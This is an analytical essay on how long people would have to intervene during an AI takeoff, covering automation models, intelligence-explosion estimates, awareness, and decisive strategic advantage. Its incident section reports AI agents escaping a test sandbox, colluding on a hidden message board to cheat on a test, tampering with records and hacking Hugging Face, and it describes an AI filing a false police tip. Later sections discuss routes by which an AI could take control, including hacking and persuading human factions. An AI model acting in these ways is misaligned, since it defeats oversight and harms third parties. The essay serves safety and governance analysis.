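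In GATE the share of tasks that AI can automate stays at a low initial level until effective compute reaches a threshold. It then rises in a straight line with each order of magnitude:

share automated = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (orders of magnitude past the threshold ÷ size of the gap)

*f*₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start. If *f*₀ is close to zero and the gap is four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about another 25% of tasks.

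The paper says the threshold could also be read as the point where AI has automated 10% or 20% of tasks. In Davidson's model, the four orders of magnitude begin at 20%. If they began near zero instead, AI would pass 20% after 0.8 of them, with 3.2 left. At half an order of magnitude a year, the window from 20% to 100% would then last 6.4 years instead of eight. Someone who copied the "four" from one model to the other could shorten the estimated window by more than a year and a half without changing any belief about AI.

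GATE is a tool for exploring assumptions, and users choose many of the inputs. For example, they can assume that displaced workers either move freely to the remaining tasks or don't move at all, which are the two extremes behind the speed-up limits above. GATE is less useful for studying intervention because the planner in the basic version foresees everything. The model therefore leaves out surprise and the need to persuade a government that something is happening.

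### Starting when AI can do all of the research

At full automation the problem with *f* largely disappears, because no human tasks remain to hold back the rest. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has used this milestone as its starting point. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define it as AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They then ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the stock of chips stayed the same and only the software improved. They call such a runaway process a software intelligence explosion.

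Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of people working on it had grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed for the same result fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They looked at several such areas and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. In their model, this is enough for progress to accelerate.

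The result can be expressed as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

Davidson's 2023 study had estimated *r* at about 1.25, from data it called shaky. At that value, each doubling takes 87% as long as the previous one, and ten doublings take about six times as long as the first. Ten doublings take ten times as long as the first if *r* is 1, and about 25 times as long if *r* is 0.8. The length of the window thus depends heavily on *r*, which researchers have estimated from past human work and then applied to AI.

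Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles to rapid progress: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new system can take months. They reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so both could keep getting faster. They conclude that the first fully automated research systems could plausibly produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

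Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) puts more weight on the time each AI system takes to build its successor. Earlier models, including Eth and Davidson's, let improvement feed back continuously. If each generation instead takes a definite time, progress can approach infinity in a finite time, as it does in the simplest equations, only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, progress could still be faster than exponential, and so very fast by any ordinary standard.

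How long each new system takes to build and train also affects what people can do. If it takes three months, a nine-month window contains three rounds, and a company or regulator could demand tests between them. Forethought mentions two possible restrictions, enforced pauses at set levels of ability and a limit on how much AI may improve each month. But a faster loop makes each new system a bigger jump, which leaves fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful AI.

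### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's other main question is how many ordinary years of AI progress would fit into one year after full automation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to estimate this.

One of those inputs is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. To estimate this, they interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain an AI could become, and had others review the answers. In a reply to readers, one of the pair accepted that the uncertainty was far greater than the simulation allowed for. On that view, it would be fair to give more probability to very dramatic intelligence explosions.

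It is tempting to read Davidson's earlier estimate, a 50% chance of three normal years fitting into one, as a forecast of how long people would have. But it describes a pace, and a pace doesn't give a length of time until someone says how far away the closing milestone is:

window = normal years of progress to the closing milestone ÷ average compression on the way

Suppose that after full automation, AI advances at a steady pace of three normal years of progress per calendar year. A window that opens at full automation then lasts four months if it closes after one normal year of progress, and sixteen months if it closes after four.

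But the pace probably wouldn't be steady. Suppose it starts at the normal rate and rises exponentially, and the first twelve months still bring three years' worth of progress at the normal rate. The nearer milestone then arrives after almost seven months instead of four, and the farther one after less than fourteen instead of sixteen. Acceleration therefore brings the lengths of the two windows closer together, with the same amount of progress in the first year.

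The estimate also depends on which rate of progress counts as "normal". METR put Anthropic's recent pace at about twice the historical rate, so three historical years of progress would take a year and a half at that pace. A forecaster who switches from the historical rate to the recent one can therefore halve the compression figure while still expecting the same events.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

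Cotra has proposed a way to mark progress through the wide range between 20% and full automation without counting tasks. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, published in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen if all the people suddenly stopped working.

In farming, output would fall to nothing without people, because tractors need drivers. *Adequacy* is the first point at which AI could carry on the work without people, however badly. *Parity* comes when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people. *Supremacy* comes when the work would go better with no people involved, as in chess, where a human partner can now only make the computer play worse.

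Cotra applies each test to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and would probably reach it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy would follow within a year after that. A window from research adequacy to supremacy would last about three years, and one that opened at parity would last less than a year.

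The production milestones come later because they require robots and physical skills. Cotra thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, it could trivially take over the world if it wanted to. But in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that AI able to sustain itself without people might never arrive. Anyone who agrees with him should not use a production milestone to mark when the window closes, because the window might then never close.

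Adequacy would be a poor warning sign because AI could reach it without anyone knowing. When AI can only just keep research going by itself, no company has a reason to let it try. Cotra wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached this milestone. Parity has a similar problem, though a company could get some evidence by leaving a research project entirely to AI agents for a few weeks and comparing the results.

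"Full automation" also needs a threshold. Cotra earlier defined it as the point where firing a leading company's whole technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a figure she called pretty arbitrary. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sets the limit at about 5%. In spring 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of reaching that threshold by the end of 2028 at 26%, and the chance of parity in AI research at 30%. The two estimates are close, which suggests that Greenblatt expects AI to get from parity to nearly full automation quickly.

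Subtracting one published median date from another can badly overstate the time between two milestones. Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and for top-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years, half as long, counting futures in which parity comes before 2035. Long tails of slow outcomes push the later median date back, as they did in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

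These dates have already started to look too late. The median forecast for research parity was early 2030 for Cotra and early 2031 for Greenblatt. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra wrote that by early March, one of her January forecasts, about the length of software tasks AI could complete, had clearly been too conservative. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research is earlier, at the end of 2028, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

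### Years in which nobody would act

One objection to starting the window early is that it counts time people would never use. Suppose AI could automate 20% of tasks in 2027 and all of them in 2030, but no government pays attention until 2029. On Davidson's measure the window lasts three years, but no government acts in the first two.

This is a good objection to quoting the three years by themselves. Subtracting the two years it took to notice the danger leaves one year, the same result as counting from 2029. But only counting from the earlier date shows that noticing the danger a year sooner would double the time left to act.

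Companies could also act. Eth and Davidson want them to build strong technical safeguards before they automate AI research, and to watch for early signs of an explosion. Both steps would be largely too late if they began at full automation. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds that safety research is probably most valuable on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. Those systems exist only during the early part of the window, and a fast takeoff leaves less time to study them.

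Still, early attention to AI can speed up automation as well as help people intervene. In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can readily automate about 6% of tasks, well before the clock starts at 20%. They then spend much more on chips and research, which brings full automation closer. The model has no similar point at which regulators start paying attention.

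## Windows that open when the public or governments become aware

A window based on capability forecasts includes the months in which somebody could step in, but a government can't use those months if it doesn't know what an AI company has built. This is the argument for opening the window later, when someone able to act learns that there is a reason to act.

In the reconstruction of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, superintelligence arrives 10.3 months after the superhuman coder. If a government heard about the coder six months late, its window would last only 4.3 months. By the time it heard, the company would already have had superhuman AI researchers for more than a month.

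Awareness is hard to date because engineers may know about a problem long before their managers do, and managers long before officials or the public. People can also see signs of danger without treating them as a reason to act, which is the subject of the best-known argument about awareness and AI.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

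Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). On his reading, people in a group hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm lets them all leave without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. As a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* points out, the alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

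Yudkowsky argued that AGI has no such alarm. People haven't agreed on any result that would make it respectable to act, and the experts may not provide one. Important technologies have often seemed decades away, even to leading scientists, five years before they arrived. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought it was too early to start working on the problem. If they were waiting for a sign that everyone would accept, it might not come in time.

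A commenter discussing the essay on the forum MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite record, because people had been predicting it was ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. The objection is fair, but it only slightly weakens the argument, since a long run of false alarms gives people another reason to ignore a real one.

Events since then partly support Yudkowsky. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* recounts that many people once proposed chess, Go or the Turing test as the sign that AGI was close, but most people did not conclude that it was when AI passed each of them. The page suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but there was no such agreement.

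Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). Grace doubted that embarrassment explains most of the hesitation in the smoky room, because someone who sees two calm neighbours might reasonably conclude that there is no fire. Grace also pointed out that societies have acted on many large risks without anything like a fire alarm, as evidence built up, people argued about it in public, and taking the risk seriously gradually stopped seeming strange.

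A forecaster who uses Yudkowsky's alarm to date the window's opening will find a single date or, more likely, none before the window closes. On Grace's account, awareness grows gradually, so the opening date depends on how much awareness the forecaster requires, and from whom.

### What companies know before anyone else

An AI company usually knows more about its systems than any government does, and the gap is widest for systems it hasn't released. "Internal deployment" means using an AI inside the company that built it, for instance to write code or run experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes internally deployed systems as the ones the AI research community sees and understands least.

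The law does little to close this gap. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies have to disclose very little about AI they only use themselves, and most of their legal duties begin when they release a system to others. Private use also lacks the informal scrutiny that follows a release, when customers and researchers find faults and companies often fix them once the public can see them.

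A company can automate its research without releasing the AI that does it, so outsiders may not know that takeoff has begun. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before selling it. Anyone who judges progress by what is on sale will be six months behind, and the faster the research goes, the more progress they will miss. If the company never releases the model, outsiders may learn about it only from a leak, as they do in *AI 2027*.

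Companies might hold back models for good reasons. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 24, 2026). This would protect the public from misuse, but it would also remove the main way outsiders learn what AI can do. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

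### How long people took to find out in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

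Most of the early dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since first forbidden internet access | Days since break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | May 26 | 0 | – |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | 46 | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party | July 16 | 51 | 5 |
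| OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | July 21 | 56 | 10 |
| OpenAI publishes its full report, as do METR and Redwood | August 26 | 92 | 46 |
| Euronews reports that the European Commission has sent OpenAI formal questions | October 14 | 141 | 95 |
| California sues OpenAI | November 16 | 174 | 128 |

The public learned who was responsible ten days after the break-in and eight weeks after the first forbidden internet access.

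It is harder to say when OpenAI became aware. In late May, one of its teams noticed some of the internet access and saw an agent using the message board. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the company opened a security investigation. The investigation's leaders did not know the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and the break-in followed within days. On July 19, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face.

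OpenAI was aware about six weeks before the break-in if one team's knowledge counts, but became aware eight days after it if the people running the response had to understand the problem.

Outsiders learned all this piecemeal. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told the police about the attack without knowing who was behind it. When OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility on July 21, it did not mention the message board or the signs in May. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised some without giving a date.

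Early news reports also placed the start of the incident much too late. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* repeated a Reuters report that dated the escape from the test environment to between July 11 and 13. The public learned only in August that the agents had been leaving each other messages for months, and even then accounts differed. After a presentation by OpenAI executives, Fortune (2026) reported that the company discovered the messages in early July and shut the operation down. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had cleared the message board as a side effect of other repairs.

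The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or response, and Greenblatt notes that nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13. The May date in the table therefore depends on OpenAI's own account.

State officials demanded information fairly quickly. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were seeking answers from the company. Alabama's attorney general then announced a subpoena on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

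California sued OpenAI almost four months after the company's disclosure. Its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If California is right about the 80 cases, the incident with the best public record is one of many, and outsiders can't date most of the others.

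A smaller incident at Anthropic took longer to surface. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described this and similar cases on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The police had received the tip in July, but it was marked as spam. Like Hugging Face in the first days after its break-in, they had evidence of the event but didn't know what had caused it.

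In the reconstruction of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the last stage of takeoff, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, takes slightly less than two months. A two-month delay that did little harm in 2026 could use up that whole stage.

None of these delays is a good direct estimate of how long people would take in a takeoff. They may be too long, because people don't treat a spam message as an emergency and because the break-in was over well before California sued. They may also be too short. Greenblatt reports that the agents at OpenAI tampered with some records of their work but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An AI that was trying to deceive people could stay hidden for longer.

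The incident does not settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Grace either. In OpenAI's account, a warning never reached the right people, and there is no sign that anyone kept quiet for fear of embarrassment. But the incident fits Grace's view somewhat better, because it shows that officials will act on a frightening event without first agreeing that AGI is near.

### Whether the public and governments are already aware

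By one standard, Americans are already aware. In October 2026 the polling organisation AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

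If the window opens when most people are concerned, it had opened in the United States by September 2026. The polls don't show when it opened, since a majority may have formed much earlier.

However, concern is an easy milestone to meet. Someone can tell a pollster that AI might threaten humanity and then not think about it again for a month. This may be why the AI Futures Project found no change in its chosen measure of public salience in August, weeks before these polls. A worried voter also may not know what a government should stop. "Too fast" could refer to job losses, chatbots for children or the automation of AI research, and each would call for a different law.

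A stricter standard for awareness is knowledge of a specific danger. The public has known since July 21 that AI agents can escape a leading company's test environment and attack another company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. Specialists already had evidence of similar behaviour, as METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder.

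Officials' knowledge was less precise than their statements suggest. The coalition of 15 states complained that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only. This understandable mistake matters because many legal duties begin at release. A legislature that believed the model had been released might write a law that covers products but not internal testing.

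People inside the companies know more. Axios found that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Readers of the article learned about the employees' fears but couldn't inspect the models or judge which group was right.

The evidence is mixed on the strictest standard, readiness to act. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

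These measures should help people find out about problems sooner. An auditor might have asked in June what the team at OpenAI had seen in May. But an auditor who finds a dangerous training run still needs someone to stop it, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. The accord is reasonable evidence that the US government is worried and wants to know more, but much weaker evidence that it would halt a company's research.

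A forecaster in December 2026 could say, from the same facts, that the window had been open for months or that it had not yet opened, depending on which milestone for awareness they chose.

### Acting before the public knows, and knowing without power

Opening the window only when the public becomes aware leaves out everyone who can act earlier. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, as the Californian broadcaster KQED reported, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, two days before it told the public.

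OpenAI might have stopped the attack altogether if it had been watching more closely. It already monitored the reasoning of many of its AI agents, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When a single company can end the danger by switching something off, the window should open when that company becomes aware of the danger, and one day could be long enough.

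This works less well when the company has reasons not to stop. A pause costs money and may let a competitor get ahead, so managers could know about a danger for months and carry on. OpenAI paused some training after the incident, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. But by then it was facing journalists, state officials and an outside investigation, so it is hard to tell how much the company would have done if nobody else had known.

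Public awareness matters most in such cases because it brings in people who can force a company to act. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. That would shorten the time between when a company finds out and when everyone else does.

But knowing about a problem is of little use without the power to intervene. The European Commission knew of OpenAI's role by July 21, when it became public, yet its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began only on August 2. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had also broken into outside organisations during testing, voluntarily gave the Commission documents. Its AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

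The Commission may have less power than it appears to, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which both incidents happened. Others think the companies could still have broken the law by failing to assess the risks of their internal research. On December 6, almost five months after the break-in, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

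A sensible opening date has to take both knowledge and power into account. For any one person or institution, it is:

opening date = the date they learn of the danger or the date they gain the power to act, whichever is later

The window as a whole opens on the earliest of these dates. The Commission's date would be August 2, twelve days after it learned who was responsible. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, the Commission has no opening date for this kind of danger, however much it knows. OpenAI always had the power to stop its own tests, so its date depends on when people with the authority to stop them found out. The team that noticed the signs in May may not have had that authority, because knowing about a problem does not give a researcher permission to shut down a colleague's experiment. OpenAI has since made clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve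 restarting it.

Governments can prepare by creating legal powers before they need them. Lawmakers wrote the AI Act's enforcement powers before anyone had heard of this incident. If the break-in had happened a month later, the Commission could have sent binding questions on the day it found out, but it would still have depended on the companies to tell it that their models were involved.

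## Closing the window when one side gains a decisive advantage

The argument for closing the window at a shift of power, rather than at a level of AI ability, is that people who know about a danger and have the power to act on it can later lose that power. Suppose a government orders a company to switch off a superintelligent AI. The order will probably work, however intelligent the AI is, if the police can still enter the data centre and cut the electricity, but it won't if the company or the AI can keep them out.

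For now, outsiders have many ways to stop an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. On this view, the window stays open until someone can withstand such measures or deter others from using them.

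### Whose advantage it is

Bostrom's 2014 book calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes him as defining as a lead, in technology and in other ways, large enough to achieve "complete world domination". The definition covers only what the holder could do. Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail. The advantage could therefore arrive long before any takeover, but once it did, everyone else would depend on the holder's restraint.

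A decisive advantage is hard to identify even in hindsight. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States might have had one just after the Manhattan Project, if it had been willing to bomb Soviet cities and quickly build more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside the Manhattan Project would have found it hard to do so.

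Grace's remark matters here because who the window closes for depends on who holds the advantage. If a state holds it, the window closes for foreign governments, but the state's own courts, officials and voters may still be able to change its course, though they could lose that ability later. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, warns that a state with automated factories and weapons would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, and argues that this need has supported political accountability.

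A company would also have to be strong enough to defy its own government. In the 2014 discussion, Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize an economically dominant company's assets by force than to let it take over the world's resources. This fits Binder's report that the US government recently put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities. But Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than fighting it, probably after the company's own AI systems have taken control of the company.

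If an AI gains the decisive advantage, the window closes for everyone, including the people who built it. However, an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to rule the world, for instance by launching an attack that destroyed both civilisation and itself. A window defined by decisive advantage would then never close, even though nobody would be left to intervene.

### What a six-month lead is worth

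Suppose the leading AI project is six months ahead of its closest rival and each does all its own research. On January 1 the leader automates its research and starts to advance ten times as fast. The rival needs until July 1 to reach the same point, and then it speeds up as well. By July the leader has made five years' worth of normal progress. Both now move at the same pace, so the rival stays six calendar months behind, but those six months contain five years of normal progress:

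lead in normal progress = lead in calendar time × research speed-up

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same arithmetic when it describes a decade of AI development fitting into one year.

Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) uses military history to estimate how large a lead would give one side a decisive advantage. Since the Industrial Revolution, weapons have become obsolete so fast that a great power with a 30-year lead over everyone else could probably have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would get such an opportunity, even in a fairly gradual takeoff.

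A few months later he realized that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing in the argument. They behave differently. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both equally, the gap in seconds shrinks.

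In the example, the wind would be research that both projects can use. Suppose the leader's method for automating research leaks on the first day, so both projects speed up together. The leader is still half a year of normal progress ahead, but at ten times the old speed, the rival makes that much progress in about 18 days. The same initial lead can therefore become five years of progress or a few weeks of calendar time, depending on how much the two sides share.

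Kokotajlo concluded that a widely distributed takeoff makes any one project much less likely to gain a decisive advantage, though he still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start could probably get one. Ideas may also spread less between projects during a takeoff. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know the secrets and no human spies could join the team. That seems plausible for the later stages, but fewer leaks wouldn't help a leader whose rival had already stolen the model, which Lifland and colleagues expect China to be able to do.

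### Turning research into power

Five years of progress in AI research doesn't by itself produce five years of progress in weapons, because someone has to turn the research into a force that others can't resist. Some ways of doing this are much faster than others.

Cyberattacks need the fewest physical steps. An AI could find flaws in a network, then write and run the code to exploit them, using only existing computers. To dominate a country this way, it would also have to keep control while the defenders repaired their systems or unplugged them.

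Persuasion needs little new equipment either, but it can go only as fast as people can be won over. In the 2014 discussion, one reader gave the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others objected that disease and local rebels were responsible for much of the Spanish victory. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have local allies as well. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge when the war ended. On this account, an AI could take control without being stronger than humanity if it were useful enough to some people.

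New weapons require design, testing and manufacturing. Hendrycks and Khoja mention advanced missile defences, new kinds of drones and highly destructive cyberweapons. Of these, an effective missile defence might matter most, because it could let a state attack a nuclear power without fearing retaliation. But Hendrycks and Khoja think the larger advantage would come from developing and fielding one breakthrough after another faster than anyone else.

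The slowest route to a decisive advantage is to build a larger industrial base than everyone else. Binder argues that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate robots, since remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, but factories would still have to make the robots.

### How fast robots and factories could multiply

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world could be making per year by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027.

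| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | Ambitious but plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

For four-legged robots, the central estimate lies between the two columns, at 8–15 million a year. Much of 2028 would be spent building factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. A Western company could instead convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

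Drones are the most likely of these to matter early in a conflict. Ukraine's producers started in small workshops and grew to make more than two million drones a year without purpose-built factories.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and workers run everything, and they leave out robots that build more robots. Both assumptions could make their estimates too slow for a takeoff. Binder's calculation includes machines that make machines. It uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the whole system could expand if robots did all the work and most output went into further growth. Assuming no new technology, production would double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

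That growth rate applies to an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double, because robots and the tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

An industrial lead is therefore worth little at first. Once two countries' automated economies are both doubling at the same rate, the leader's advantage in production is:

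2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

In Binder's example, production doubles every year, so a two-year lead gives the leader four times as much production as the other side. At that rate, a six-month lead gives only 1.4 times as much. If production doubled every month, a six-month lead would give 64 times as much. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. These would come only after industry had moved from AI-directed human workers to self-replicating machines, and then towards atomically precise manufacturing.

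They also ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. This is a real possibility because China builds factories quickly. If it happened, the first side to reach superintelligence would not be the one that closes the window.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought describes a way to gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a larger economy can build more workers, so its growth rate may rise with its size. Output then follows a curve like this, where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed:

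Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output and the other 40%, they don't trade, and k is such that the larger bloc's output would become infinite after ten years. (Real growth would hit physical limits before then.) The smaller bloc looks like a serious competitor for most of the decade. The larger bloc starts with 1.5 times the smaller bloc's output and has twice as much after five years, six times as much after nine years, and about 51 times as much a little over a month before the end of the tenth year.

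The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%.

The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which may be harder. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their services to factories in Germany, where the AI would teach workers to build robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent that spread. A group of allies is more likely to manage it than one country alone, perhaps by extending today's export controls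 on chips.

A single company would have to grow much faster. In Forethought's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on advanced AI. Its machinery would have to double every month to overtake the $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Forethought first thought this unlikely so soon after AGI, but later judged it more plausible if a software intelligence explosion had already given the company far better AI.

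The LessWrong comment goes further and says that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a long enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe"), provided nobody attacks it or imposes a very strict trade embargo. Other countries would be considering those same interventions, so the comment describes what happens if they don't intervene while the window is open.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated such a contest between two blocs thousands of times, varying the assumptions widely. In the runs with self-improving AI where the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 simulated years, it took about ten years on average to get there. Without self-improving AI, gaps that large were rare and took longer to develop.

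Sytsma also tested intervention by the follower once the leader has five times its income. A strong attempt to deny the leader computing power and supplies prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. If AI can improve itself, a forecaster who closed the window at the 100-fold gap would therefore include years in which economic measures hardly ever worked.

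The model doesn't include wars or alliances, and Sytsma stresses that economic dominance doesn't by itself let a country coerce others. A bloc with a hundredth of its rival's income might still have nuclear weapons.

### Weeks or years after superintelligence

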